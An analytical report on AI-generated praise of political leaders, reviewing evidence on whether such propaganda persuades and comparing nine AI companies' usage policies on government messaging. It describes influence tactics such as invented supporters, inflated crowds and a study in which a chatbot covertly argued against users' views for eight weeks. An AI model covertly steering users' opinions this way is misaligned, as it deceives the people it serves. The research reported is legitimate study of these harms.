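Synthetic praise could multiply until it proves nothing, as the Soviet names did. It has plainly begun to multiply in some places, including Trump's account. Strangers paid by the view probably made many of the songs about Ibrahim Traoré, so a flood of praise for him shows at most that such praise has an audience. It is less certain that the praise is losing its value. The Cameroonians who mocked Biya's montage online took it as a sign of his absence. The theory predicts this kind of discounting, but these were commenters in one country, and nobody has measured the same thing over time.

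There is also evidence that cheaper praise doesn't always lead to more of it. Lower costs allow a ruler to flood a country with his portrait, but he still needs a reason to do so. Fidesz ran the heaviest AI campaign in the European Union and hardly used it to praise Viktor Orbán. Chinese state media make AI cartoons of eagles and cats but not of Xi Jinping. Beacken and colleagues also found that local conditions matter more than the technology.

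More praise doesn't necessarily mean more cults, because a portrait doesn't pressure anyone to join in. If anything, rulers who want proof of loyalty should care less about pictures and more about who defends them in person. When Trump's press secretary defended the video that showed the Obamas as apes, she put her own name to something his White House soon disowned. Whoever generated the video risked much less. Marquez's argument implies that Trump could read such defences as evidence of loyalty, but we can only infer that he does.

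### Back to real crowds

Rulers might instead return to displays that software can't fake, though the evidence for this is weak. Biya held a real rally days after people ridiculed his AI video, and the junta in Burkina Faso had tens of thousands of people in the streets of Ouagadougou while the AI songs were spreading around the world. But rulers never stopped holding rallies, and Biya needed the north's votes whatever people thought of his video.

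His rally does show why the prediction can't hold for everyone. AFP's reporters were there and could see how few people had come. A ruler with real supporters gains from an event where outsiders can count the crowd, while a ruler without them is better off with a film. If so, popular governments would start inviting more reporters to their rallies, and unpopular ones would invite fewer and release more footage, but no one seems to have checked whether this is happening.

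A real crowd also needs trusted witnesses to be convincing. Burkina Faso's junta has driven out or frightened many of the journalists who could have vouched for its crowds. When a video of a protest in Belgrade circulated as a march for Traoré, a viewer in Nairobi had little reason to believe it less than genuine footage from Ouagadougou.

Neighbours walk past Syria's shop windows every day, so they can't dismiss the displays there as AI. A government that wants the same credibility could therefore put more pressure on people where they live and work, demanding portraits in shops and attendance at meetings. That would be worse for citizens than bad videos. Wedeen reports that imprisonment and torture declined in Syria in the 1990s as the cult partly replaced them. If easily made fakes weaken what a cult can do, some rulers may return to imprisonment and torture. This is speculation, and none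 of the AI cases yet shows a government making that switch.

### Drowning out critics

A government might not care whether its praise proves anything if there is enough of it to crowd out everything else. Musser points out that quality hardly matters in a campaign meant to distract, so a propagandist can skip human review and pay the lowest price. Taiwanese fact-checkers and officials told Daepp's team that much of the propaganda they saw tried to distort how common an opinion looked online. Repetition can also persuade people through the "illusory truth effect", which *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* describes as people coming to find a statement truer simply because they have met it before.

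The closest match is Rwanda, where the pro-Kagame network wrote so many of the posts under the *Rwanda Classified* hashtag that anyone who opened it had to scroll past them. But people could still find the investigation elsewhere online.

Hungary is evidence against the prediction, since Fidesz published more than Tisza but got less engagement. China is weaker evidence against it. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* cites a monitoring project that recorded a continuing rise in public dissent there, even as the state's digital controls grew. But those controls rely more on censorship and surveillance than on flooding people with content, and the count doesn't show how many protests there would have been without them.

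The difference between Rwanda and Hungary may come from how readers find posts. A hashtag or comment section shows whatever people have posted to it, so whoever posts most fills most of it. A Facebook feed shows more of what people react to, so one good post can be seen more than a thousand dull ones. If so, posting in bulk will hide criticism in places like search results, hashtags and the comments under newspaper articles, but hide little of it elsewhere. Comparing the same campaign on both kinds of page would test this, and the Rwandan network would be a good place to start.

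## Does AI-made praise change what people think of a ruler?

A flood of praise can drown out critics without persuading anybody. Researchers don't seem to have directly tested whether it also makes people think better of the ruler, which would mean showing citizens AI-made praise of their own sitting leader and then asking what they think of him. The nearest experiments used hand-edited flattering videos, AI-generated supporters of a small movement, faked attacks on politicians, and chatbots that argue about policy. They suggest that a flattering video can raise a politician's rating by a few points, at least for the few minutes before the survey ends.

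### Flattering videos of Trump and Biden

Kevin Munger and Valerie Li ran the closest test in June 2024, shortly before Joe Biden withdrew from the presidential race. They used popular TikTok "edits", short clips of a famous person set to dramatic music with filters and visual effects. Some edits made the politician look attractive, and others made him look powerful and intimidating. The final sample of 2,303 American adults watched either three political edits, including one of Trump and one of Biden, or three edits of celebrities (Dolan 2025, *TikTok “edits” can reshape how voters see politicians, study suggests*). They then rated the politicians from 0 to 100.

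The intimidating edit of Trump, then the challenger, raised his rating by 3.1 points, and the attractive edit raised it by 2.2. Neither edit of Biden, then the sitting president, detectably changed his rating.

All four edits made viewers find the politicians better-looking, and Biden's attractive edit produced the biggest gain. A video can therefore make a leader look better without making anyone like him more. The researchers thought Trump's edits were better made, which may explain the difference between the two politicians' results. Viewers may instead have judged the sitting president on his record. The gains were fairly similar among Republicans and Democrats, so such videos may also work on people who aren't already fans.

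People made these videos without generative AI, but AI could probably do the same job. In *Perceptions of AI-generated profile pictures* (2026), 817 American adults rated AI-generated portraits as higher quality than professional photographs of the same people. They gave a picture a lower rating when told that AI had made it. AI video may be less effective than it looks, though. *The Promise of AI-Generated Video Designs for Survey Experiments in International Relations* (2026) compared an AI-generated video with written versions of the same scenario, and the video did less well than the researchers had expected.

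Munger and Li's participants were also paid to watch, and they saw each politician once. Trump's followers may see dozens of such images in a weekend, while his opponents can scroll past them.

### Invented supporters and inflated crowds

In South Africa, some groups that want the Western Cape province to become independent have used AI to invent supporters who aren't white. In *Synthetic Diversity*, Wack and Parry (2025) rebuilt one of the groups' advertisements to test whether this works. Three AI avatars read the same script, and only their apparent ethnicity differed. The final sample was 875 people from the province, 130 of whom saw no video.

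Black participants who saw the Black avatar thought that more of their neighbours would vote for independence than did Black participants who saw another avatar. The effect was 0.12 in standardised units, or roughly seven more supporters per hundred residents in their estimates, with a plausible range of one to thirteen. The Black avatar didn't make them feel significantly warmer towards the movement. Across the whole sample, matching the avatar to the viewer had no significant effect on either measure. One significant result among several could be chance, but a campaign that invents supporters would hope for this one because it concerns how much support people think the movement has.

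Altered pictures of crowds can also mislead people about how many people attended. Scholz and Weidmann (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving?*, used an image generator to enlarge or shrink the crowds in social media pictures of protests. Participants gave higher estimates for the enlarged crowds and lower ones for the shrunken crowds. A government could add people to pictures of its own rallies and remove them from pictures of the opposition's.

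A larger crowd doesn't necessarily change people's opinion of the cause. *The effects of turnout at major climate protests on politically-interested bystanders* (Schieferdecker, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments run around real demonstrations during a German national election. People who learned the turnout thought the movement more effective, but their views on the environment and their voting intentions didn't change.

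A ruler may only need to change what people believe about each other's opinions of him. Someone who dislikes him but thinks the neighbours adore him has a good reason to keep quiet. None of these experiments can show whether a faked rally has that effect, because they dealt with a fringe movement and protesters, in countries where people can criticise the government without much danger.

### When viewers know it is fake

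Most AI pictures of rulers are obviously artificial, so it matters whether they can still affect people who know that. The best evidence comes from deepfakes that attack politicians rather than praise them. Michael Hameleers and colleagues showed more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands either a genuine speech or a deepfake of a politician saying something completely out of character. The American deepfake showed Nancy Pelosi, a leading Democrat, sympathising with the rioters who stormed the Capitol. Petrova (2026) reports in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* that viewers found the fakes much less believable than the real speeches, yet still thought worse of the politicians. Fact-checks made the videos even less believable but didn't repair the damage, most of which had faded by the end of the week.

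In Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), the philosopher Cailin O'Connor says that seeing a public figure do something bad in a political advertisement can leave viewers with negative feelings even if they know the advertisement is synthetic.

Praise may not work as well as attack. In Hameleers's experiment, the damage was greatest among people who had liked the politician, since everyone else's opinion was already low. By the same logic, praise has the most room to improve opinions among people who dislike the ruler, but they are the least likely to accept it. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes an experiment in which participants watched a real clip of Trump urging Americans to take precautions against COVID-19. Among Republicans, 81% believed it was real, compared with 58% of Democrats. If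 many opponents reject real footage that makes a president look responsible, a picture of him as a superhero is unlikely to win them over.

The fading may matter less outside experiments, since a ruler can post again the next day. When American participants in Hameleers's study saw the deepfake twice, they thought even worse of Pelosi, though they didn't find it more believable. But two viewings are far fewer than people would get from years of portraits.

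### What an "AI-generated" label does

The experiments on labels measured different things, which may be why their results seem to disagree. In half of Wack and Parry's videos, a note beside the avatar said that AI tools had created the video. The note made no significant difference to how much support participants felt or thought others felt. On average, participants considered it fairly likely that the video was AI-made (2.84 on a scale from 0 to 4), so many of them may have learned little from the note.

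In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), participants read an article about a policy, with or without an AI label. Those who saw the label thought the article was less accurate, but the label had limited other effects. A test of videos by the foundation of a political consultants' trade association found a stronger effect. It added AI disclaimers to real and fake videos, and the disclaimers made voters more distrustful and less receptive to the message, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026).

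An AI label should weaken the effect of a fake rally more than that of a picture of a president as a king, because the king picture contains no factual claim to check. Labels may also matter less to Trump's supporters than to other Americans. In a 2026 survey that FiftyPlusOne cites, 27% of Republicans said AI was mostly bad, compared with 42% of Democrats.

### Chatbots that argue

The largest experiments tested text. In 2024 Josh Goldstein and colleagues reported an early one with 8,221 Americans. About 24% of those who read no article agreed with the claims of covert foreign propaganda, compared with 47% of those who read the real propaganda and 44% of those who read articles by GPT-3, a model from 2020.

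In later experiments, people talked to a chatbot, and the effects grew as the models improved. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reviews these experiments. An analysis of seven studies from 2023 to 2025 found AI about as persuasive as people. Hause Lin and colleagues had chatbots talk to voters before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, and the effects were several times larger than those of typical political advertisements. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), which covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, chatbots moved opinions about five points more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable effects on behaviour as well as attitudes.

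These results are hard to apply to images or songs. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, defines persuasion as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject. Chatbots seem to persuade this way, by offering facts and answering each person's objections, whereas a hymn to Ibrahim Traoré gives no reasons.

A better comparison is with chatbots that describe a government favourably, as Chinese ones do. The most realistic test so far is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The researchers built their own chatbot, which 3,160 Americans used for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.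 Another group used an unmodified chatbot and then had a single conversation with one that argued openly.

| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical length of the passages about basic income | 54 words per conversation | 212 words |
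| Increase in users' sense that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, in standard deviations | 0.13 | 1.55 |

The shift of 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary) was only 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The one-point change in support was too small to distinguish from chance.

One reason for the weak result is that 40% of the people in the hidden group never saw the chatbot mention basic income. But passing mentions seem to be weak even when people see them. Velez and colleagues corrected for the missed mentions by dividing the average effect by 51 percentage points, the increase in the share of people who received the message. The corrected effect was 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Users whose earlier habits gave the chatbot more openings received over twice as many persuasive messages but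 didn't change their minds any more than the others.

The researchers chose basic income partly because few Americans hold firm views on it. People usually have firmer views about their president, so a hidden campaign for him would probably have less effect. But the users in this experiment lived in a country with many competing chatbots, and those in the hidden group became less willing to keep using the product or recommend it. That is a bigger problem for a company than for a government that blocks foreign chatbots and sets the rules for domestic ones, because the government's citizens can't easily find a chatbot without the slant. They may also ask about the leader directly, in which case the chatbot can praise the leader without first changing the subject.

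### Trump's approval ratings

Outside experiments, the obvious measure is a ruler's popularity. AsiaOne's *With AI memes, Trump promotes mythical version of himself* (2026) reports a July 2026 poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago. In the poll, 33% of American adults approved of how Trump was doing his job, and 15% strongly approved, down from 22% shortly after he took office. He posted more AI images over the same period, so they haven't made him popular.

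This doesn't show that the images had no effect, or that they hurt him. Petrol prices had risen by nearly 30% in a year because of the war with Iran, and most Americans were unhappy with how he was handling the economy. Suppose that prices and the war lowered his rating by ten points and the images raised it by two. The polls would show a fall of eight points, and the images would look useless. If the images had instead lowered his rating by two points, the fall would be twelve, and nobody could tell from the polls how much of it the images had caused. Falling ratings could also have prompted more AI posts, as may have happened with Fidesz in Hungary.

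A small effect would be hard to see in polls. If a third of adults saw the images and warmed to Trump by three points out of 100, as Munger and Li's viewers did, the national average would rise by one point, which is less than an ordinary poll's margin of error. The July poll also can't reflect the burst of images over Labor Day weekend, which came later.

### The case that supply doesn't matter

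Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, argue that people have greatly overestimated AI's influence on elections. AI makes more propaganda available, but propaganda works only if people see it and accept it. Voters have limited time and already receive more messages than they can take in, so one more picture makes little difference. Those who want false stories can already find plenty, and an old photograph with a false caption usually works well enough. People trust a message because they trust its source, and better graphics can't make an untrusted source credible.

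*Don't Panic (Yet)* bases its argument on a long record of weak results from political advertising. It cites 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in American general elections, whose average effect on voters' choices was zero. In another experiment, a campaign showed 1.7 million voters an average of 754 advertisements each over eight months and barely affected them. Repetition also has limits, since hearing Trump's false statements repeatedly made Republicans more likely to believe them but Democrats less likely.

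The newest evidence mostly supports Simon and Altay on elections. Velez and colleagues' hidden campaign had about as much effect as an ordinary campaign advertisement. Tadepalli finds no sign that AI persuasion is working outside experiments, even though every campaign and intelligence agency can use it. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also thinks AI's advantage over professionals probably disappears outside the lab. It is hard to be sure, because a successful hidden campaign would leave few traces.

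Simon and Altay wrote about democracies, and some of their reasons don't apply to closed countries. They accept that AI content could have more influence where few other messages circulate, and that flooding people with content is a concern when they don't know whom to trust and can't control what they see. These conditions fairly describe Burkina Faso under its junta. Their point that AI can't make a stranger's account trustworthy also applies less to a president, whose supporters already trust his account.

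### Rallying, distracting and wearing people down

Simon and Altay's evidence is mainly about changing votes, but a ruler may instead want to keep existing supporters enthusiastic. Kevin Madden, a Republican strategist, told the Associated Press that Trump's posts can energise his base, but the voters likely to decide the midterm elections "are not going to be won over with memes". FiftyPlusOne speculates that AI campaign videos are made for online influencers who already like the candidate, and that they bring in donations and followers.

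The polls don't support this, though it may be right. A rally aims to excite people who already strongly approve, and their share of the public fell by nearly a third. The images may have slowed that fall, or they may have kept the remaining enthusiasts busy without creating new ones. Donations, volunteering and turnout would be better measures than approval, because supporters can become more active without changing their opinion.

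Rulers may also be trying to decide what people talk about. Simon and Altay accept that politicians can influence which issues get attention, but add that the public influences politicians too. An outrageous picture reliably gets Trump into the news. Whether that helps him depends on what the coverage is about. Madden noted that a president who is posting memes isn't talking about how to fix inflation, and Andrew Bates, who worked for Biden's press office, called the posts "fever dreams". Such coverage could remind voters of the problems the pictures leave out.

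A ruler might also gain if people stop trusting what they see. In the Axios article, the political scientist Sarah Kreps says that constant vigilance is tiring and leads people to assume content is fake until proven otherwise. Wack and Parry cite an experiment suggesting that, where fakes are common, politicians caught in a scandal gain more by lying about it than by apologising. Simon and Altay cite an analysis of studies in 40 countries, in which participants were good at spotting false news but already too sceptical of true news.

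General distrust of footage also weakens real footage that flatters an incumbent. It should therefore help him most when real footage is worse for him than the fakes, for example when real footage shows his soldiers shooting at protesters.

### Sharing without believing

People often share material that they know or suspect to be false. Simon and Altay cite research on people who share news they find "interesting if true" because it would matter if it turned out to be right. Others share falsehoods because they want to disrupt a society that they feel denies them the respect they deserve. Some viewers of the Traoré videos said that the clips expressed something true even if the speeches were invented. One person interviewed by Daepp and colleagues described political memes as something people make for fun.

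View and share counts are poor evidence of persuasion. The millions of people who watched an invented speech by Traoré may include some who believed it, some who doubted it, some who found it funny and some who were barely paying attention. Sharing still helps him, because it spreads the video to others who may think it is real.

In a free country, sharing a flattering picture of the president mostly shows which side somebody is on. Under a junta like Burkina Faso's, people may also share one to protect themselves. Fear would also affect any experiment there, whereas American participants can tell a researcher that they dislike the president without fearing arrest. If people in Ouagadougou rated Traoré higher after hearing a hymn to him, the song might have improved their opinion of him or reminded them to be careful about what they said.

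## Do AI companies' rules cover a government's propaganda to its own people?

AI-made praise may change few minds, but governments keep using it, and much of the software belongs to companies that could refuse to produce such praise. Each company publishes a usage policy that sets out what customers may do with its products. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) explains that developers put these rules in their terms of service or model licences. A government press office that breaks them can therefore lose its account.

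The policies of nine companies show a fairly consistent pattern. Nearly all of them forbid customers to deceive the public, and several also forbid campaigning. Very few touch a government that openly glorifies its leader between elections. (How often the companies apply the rules is a separate question.)

### OpenAI's campaign ban

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November, forbid "political campaigning, lobbying, foreign or domestic election interference" and attempts to discourage people from voting. Because the ban includes domestic interference, it covers a government that interferes in its own country's election.

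The policy doesn't define campaigning, but OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, an undated help page, defines it as producing or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, political party or ballot measure. The messages can be text, audio or pictures, and the advocacy can be implied. The rule applies to everyone, including fans and ministries. OpenAI gives no number for "scaled", but its examples of forbidden uses include campaign emails, social media posts, comments and messages tailored to groups of voters, even if a person checks each one before it is sent. Campaigns also can't use OpenAI's models to run a public chatbot or create fake endorsements and testimonials.

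Much ordinary campaign work is still allowed. A speechwriter can use ChatGPT to draft a speech or brainstorm slogans if a person will deliver them. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated on 20 October, also permits translation.

The definition isn't limited to election periods, so OpenAI's rule would bar a ruling party from generating posts in bulk at any time. But a president isn't a candidate until he runs again, and a ministry isn't a party. OpenAI could treat large numbers of ministry posts praising a president as implied advocacy for his next candidacy, though it isn't obliged to. A military ruler who leads no party and has called no election falls outside the definition.

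OpenAI's rules on deception apply whether or not there is an election. The company forbids deceit, impersonation and the use of a person's likeness "without their consent in ways that could confuse authenticity". The likeness rule would cover the selfie of Vladimir Putin with other BRICS leaders, which somebody made with OpenAI's software, unless the other leaders had agreed to it. The rule doesn't prevent a ruler from using AI to reproduce his own likeness, because he consents to it.

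### Anthropic's rules on deception

Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks* reports that Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, replaced its blanket prohibitions on political content with limits on deceptive or disruptive uses in August 2025. Users had complained that the old rules got in the way of legitimate research and writing. The current version of the policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy* from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. A ruling party can now ask Claude for campaign material as long as the material doesn't deceive anyone.

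Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bars customers from creating fake personas to mislead people about who wrote something or "how widely a view is held", which closely describes the harm of a synthetic crowd. Customers also may not hide who is paying for messages meant to influence public opinion, or spread content through outlets that only look independent. These rules would cover the pro-Kagame network in Rwanda, and would cover a proxy like Hungary's National Resistance Movement if it concealed its sponsor.

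Some clauses apply to ordinary government business. Anthropic forbids false or misleading information "in political and electoral contexts", and its examples include claims about policies. Read literally, this covers a transport ministry that truncates a chart's axis to make its road-building look better, even three years before an election. It doesn't cover a picture of the president on a white horse, because the picture contains no claim that could be false.

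Another clause in Anthropic's rules forbids customers to plant text that misrepresents its origin in sources that search engines and AI systems use. This is a realistic concern, because Chinese party articles reached AI training data mostly through unofficial websites. But the clause applies only to people who use Anthropic's products, and the party wrote most of those articles without them.

Anthropic also forbids customers to use its models to identify content for a government to censor, or to track people's online activities and associations without their consent. OpenAI bans "social scoring", the rating of individuals by their behaviour. These clauses matter because personality cults depend on pressure as well as praise. An official who used either company's models to list employees who hadn't shared the president's birthday video would break its rules. Anthropic's policy doesn't prohibit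 him from generating a thousand birthday poems and publishing them as the ministry's own.

### Google, SpaceXSI and Meta

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), last modified on 17 December of that year, doesn't ban campaigning. It forbids undisclosed impersonation, misleading claims about "governmental or democratic processes", and passing off AI content as purely human work, but in each case only when this is done "in order to deceive". So Google's customers may make campaign videos in bulk, including misleading ones if they didn't mean to mislead. A press office can nearly always say that it meant a picture as a joke or an illustration, which is how the White House has defended many of its own.

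xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now publishes its rules under the name SpaceXSI. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), effective from 14 August, has no clause on politics, elections or governments. It does forbid deceptive impersonation, fake accounts, fabricated endorsements and evidence, and portraying someone "in a false light". The last of these would fit the altered photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong in tears.

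SpaceXSI's broadest clause forbids "misleading others or not being transparent regarding your use of AI". The drafters were probably thinking of phishing and fake accounts, which they list as examples. Read literally, the clause would be the strictest labelling rule of the nine, since it has no exception for obvious fantasy. Donald Trump's account rarely labels its AI pictures, and any unlabelled ones made with the company's software would break the rule.

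Meta has separate rules for people who download its open-weight Llama models and for customers of its newer Model API, which runs models on Meta's own computers. Each Llama version has its own undated policy, such as the *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* and the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*. The relevant clauses of the *Llama 3.1 Acceptable Use Policy* forbid users to present the model's output as human-made or to generate false online engagement. Because Llama generates text, these clauses apply more to comments and chatbots than to portraits. Meta last updated the Model API terms on 5 August 2026, according to ConductAtlas.

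The other set covers advertising on Facebook and Instagram, whatever software was used to make it. Meta's *Ads about Social Issues, Elections or Politics* requires political advertisers to obtain authorisation and asks for extra transparency from elected and appointed officials as well as candidates. Unlike OpenAI's definition of campaigning, this explicitly covers people who already hold office. Meta (2026) also requires advertisers to disclose AI use in certain cases, and since June the company has added information to advertisements that it detects were made with other companies' AI tools. These advertising rules don't apply to a president's unpaid posts on his own page.

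### Firms that sell pictures, avatars and voices

Midjourney's *Community Guidelines* forbid users of the image generator to make images "for political campaigns or to try to influence the outcome of an election". The guidelines are undated, but the rule was still there on 11 September 2026, when ConductAtlas' *Midjourney Community Guidelines* recorded it. The rule would forbid a campaign cartoon like the one that helped Prabowo Subianto in 2024, even if the picture was obviously a drawing. The guidelines also forbid misleading people about an image's nature or source at any time. They contain nothing about heroic portraits of leaders who aren't campaigning.

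Synthesia's software, whose stock avatars are copies of real actors, produced Venezuela's invented newsreaders. Voica (2024), in *Introducing new guidelines for political content on Synthesia*, announced that from 10 October that year only enterprise customers with custom avatars could make political content. Voica reasoned that the company verifies enterprise customers, and that a custom avatar, which copies a person who has agreed to it, shows viewers who is behind the message.

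Synthesia's undated *Acceptable Use Policy* still requires the company's written consent before anyone puts a stock avatar in a news broadcast or a political campaign. It also forbids propaganda that furthers a disinformation campaign. The clause against impersonating people applies only to content made on plans below the enterprise level, which is odd, since a government is much more likely than a prankster to buy an enterprise plan. Other clauses still cover some of the same conduct. *Disagreeable Content*, a help page by Diaz-Gomes, forbids all customers to make "polarizing and divisive propaganda" or to use deceptive tactics to undermine democratic processes.

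Synthesia is also the only one of the nine with a rule about how warmly a customer may praise a leader. In an example from Diaz-Gomes's *Political Content*, a stock avatar can't call John Doe "one of the greatest leaders in history", but any avatar may use the suggested rewording, that he is "commonly regarded as one of the country's great leaders".

The phrase "commonly regarded" is meant to turn an opinion into a neutral statement, and for a video about a long-dead president it probably does. For a sitting president it may make things worse. Viewers can easily discount an actor's opinion of him, but a claim about what everyone else thinks is harder to check and, in a country where criticism is dangerous, more useful to the ruler. Enterprise customers don't need the rewording, because their custom avatars may give opinions of politicians and endorse parties.

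HeyGen, a competitor, has the widest ban. Its *Content Moderation Policy* (2024), effective from 25 July, forbids political opinions, campaigning, the promotion of parties and "content related to political matters". Customers need the company's written approval to clone a public figure's voice, but that approval doesn't make political content acceptable. Read literally, the policy would bar a president from using HeyGen to greet voters in their own language and a teacher from using it to explain how parliament works.

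The voice-cloning company ElevenLabs requires any government entity to get written approval before using its service, according to its *Prohibited Use Policy* (2026), updated on 9 October. The policy's definition includes public authorities at every level, courts, and organisations that a government partly owns and that perform public functions, which would cover many state broadcasters. A ruling party usually isn't a government entity, but the company has also restricted parties. ElevenLabs' *An update on our preparation for elections* (2024) banned campaigning and the mimicking of candidates' and elected officials' voices.

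### Six cases under nine policies

Suppose that a government makes six things for its own citizens:

- The presidency posts one picture of the president as a medieval knight, labelled as AI-generated, two years before the next election.
- The ruling party releases a campaign video of a packed square full of invented people, with no label.
- The presidency dubs a speech that the president really gave into ten languages, in a clone of his own voice, with no label.
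- A press office secretly runs accounts in which invented citizens praise him.
- A ministry's public chatbot tells everyone who uses it how wise he is.
- The ruling party generates 500 versions of its slogan and posts them under its own name.

The table shows whether each company's written rules would allow the item. A dash means the company's software doesn't make that kind of thing. For the avatar and voice firms, the item is the nearest equivalent they could make, such as a talking portrait. "Approval first" means a government can't use the service until the company agrees, so the company could still refuse that particular use.

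| | Labelled heroic picture | Unlabelled fake crowd | His own voice in ten languages | Invented citizens | Ministry chatbot | 500 party slogans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Probably | No | Probably | No | Unclear | No |
| Anthropic | Yes | No | Probably | No | Yes, if users know it's AI | Yes |
| Google | Yes | No | Probably | No | Yes | Yes |
| SpaceXSI | Yes | No | Only with a label | No | Yes, if users know it's AI | Yes |
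| Meta (Llama) | – | – | – | No | Yes, if it doesn't pose as human | Yes |
| Midjourney | Yes | No | – | No | – | Not in a campaign |
| Synthesia | Enterprise customers | No | Enterprise customers | Probably not | Enterprise customers | Enterprise customers |
| HeyGen | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| ElevenLabs | Approval first | No, under the 2024 rules | Approval first | Approval first | Approval first | No, under the 2024 rules |

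Almost every company's rules prohibit the two deceptive items, the fake crowd and the invented citizens, and no company's rules clearly allow them. The rules on deception also apply between elections. Google's prohibition is a little weaker than the rest because the company would have to conclude that the customer meant to deceive, though it's hard to think of an innocent reason for inventing citizens.

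Nearly all the companies allow open praise of a government. No company that sells a general chatbot or image generator clearly prohibits the knight picture. A single labelled picture isn't "scaled" under OpenAI's definition or a campaign image under Midjourney's, and it doesn't deceive anyone. Only HeyGen prohibits it outright.

OpenAI's treatment of the slogans depends on whose name is on them. It forbids them because a party is behind them. If the presidency posted the same 500 lines two years before an election, with the president's name in place of the party's, OpenAI would have to decide whether they implied support for a candidate. Google's policy allows both versions.

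AI companies' written rules protect viewers least when a leader uses a clone of his own voice. Most companies' rules depend on whether the person in the recording consented, and a president who dubs himself has done so. SpaceXSI's transparency clause is an exception. Anthropic forbids undisclosed synthetic media that "falsely appear to come from" a real official, but a dubbed speech does come from the official. These consent and impersonation rules therefore don't protect a listener who hears a president's speech dubbed into Tamil and believes he speaks the language.

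The rules are least clear on chatbots. OpenAI bans public campaign chatbots, but a ministry could argue that a chatbot that praises the president is not a campaign chatbot because its purpose is to answer questions about passports. Anthropic, SpaceXSI and Meta require in some form that people know they are talking to a machine, but this doesn't tell users whose opinions it repeats. Anthropic's ban on misleading political information would apply if the chatbot described a hospital that doesn't exist, but might not apply to praise such as "our wise president", which is an opinion.

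Real posts are harder to classify than these examples. Trump's account published dozens of AI images over Labor Day weekend in 2026, two months before midterm elections in which other Republicans were running but he wasn't. Under OpenAI's rule, a moderator would have to judge whether a picture of him on horseback beside George Washington implied support for Republicans running for Congress. Reasonable moderators could disagree, and a cautious one would probably take no action.

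AI companies' rules therefore miss only some government propaganda. They don't cover praise that a state body publishes under its own name, that makes no checkable claim, and that doesn't mention a party or a vote. Many of the posts on Trump's feed fit this description, but almost none of the Rwandan network's do.

### What a contract can change

Several of the policies also let the company relax them for chosen customers, and governments are the customers most likely to ask.

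OpenAI may grant "case-by-case exceptions to certain restrictions" to specific partners if it thinks the use benefits society. It considers the partner, the intended use and the safeguards, and each exception covers only that partner and that use. The company's example is national security, intelligence and law enforcement work, where it still forbids mass domestic surveillance and the evasion of legal oversight. The policy doesn't list the restrictions that are open to exceptions, so it is unclear whether a government could get an exception to the campaign ban.

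Anthropic may sign contracts with "certain governmental customers" that adapt the restrictions to their public mission and legal powers, if it judges that the contract and its safeguards are enough to limit the harm. The clause doesn't specify which restrictions a contract can relax. Informing the public is part of most ministries' mission, so a press office could argue that its work qualifies. Anthropic would then have to decide whether publishing the president's portrait counts as informing the public.

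Google's exception is the loosest. The company can waive its rules for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where "substantial benefits to the public" outweigh the harm. Governments tend to believe this of their own messages. The only exceptions SpaceXSI mentions let customers bypass its safeguards with official written consent or as part of an official "red team", which tests a system by attacking it.

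Synthesia requires written consent for the use of its stock avatars and an enterprise contract for political content made with custom ones. Its verification is useful against anonymous operators, but a state broadcaster would pass it easily. HeyGen's approval covers the voice but does not lift the company's ban on political content. ElevenLabs makes permission depend on its approval, which it limits to specified services and uses, so it could let a health ministry record vaccination reminders and refuse the presidency's birthday song.

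None of these clauses requires the company to tell the public what it has agreed to. Citizens can read a rule that forbids their government to do something and have no way of finding out that it has an exception. There are familiar reasons for secrecy in military work, but it is harder to see why a voice company should not disclose that it cloned a prime minister's voice with his permission.

### The case for closing the gap

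The best argument for a stricter rule is that the campaign bans favour incumbents. Nearly everything a challenger publishes is campaigning, while an incumbent can also promote himself through official duties such as opening bridges. Under OpenAI's rules, an opposition party can't generate 500 campaign posts at any time of year, but a ministry may well be able to generate 500 posts about how well the president governs. Hungary's government already had far more money and official channels than Péter Magyar's party. A rule that blocked his party's bulk posts but allowed a ministry's would have added to that advantage.

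The bans also restrict people who have better reasons for using AI than most ministers do. OpenAI's current wording would forbid the exiled Belarusian opposition's chatbot candidate outright, and it would forbid the imprisoned Imran Khan's cloned-voice speeches if his party made them in bulk. If companies are willing to restrict opposition groups for the sake of fair elections, it's strange that they let a ruler who jails candidates use AI to produce praise of himself.

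A second argument is that the companies are already involved. A government with printing presses and a television channel doesn't need OpenAI's permission to praise itself, but OpenAI doesn't have to help. Companies can write quite specific rules about flattery, as Synthesia has done.

OpenAI also says its campaign ban is meant to give "the public, civil society, and governments more time to adapt to AI", a reason that has little to do with election day. If people need time to get used to bulk political messages from parties, they presumably need it for bulk messages from a presidency too, since few citizens are likely to notice the difference.

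### The case against

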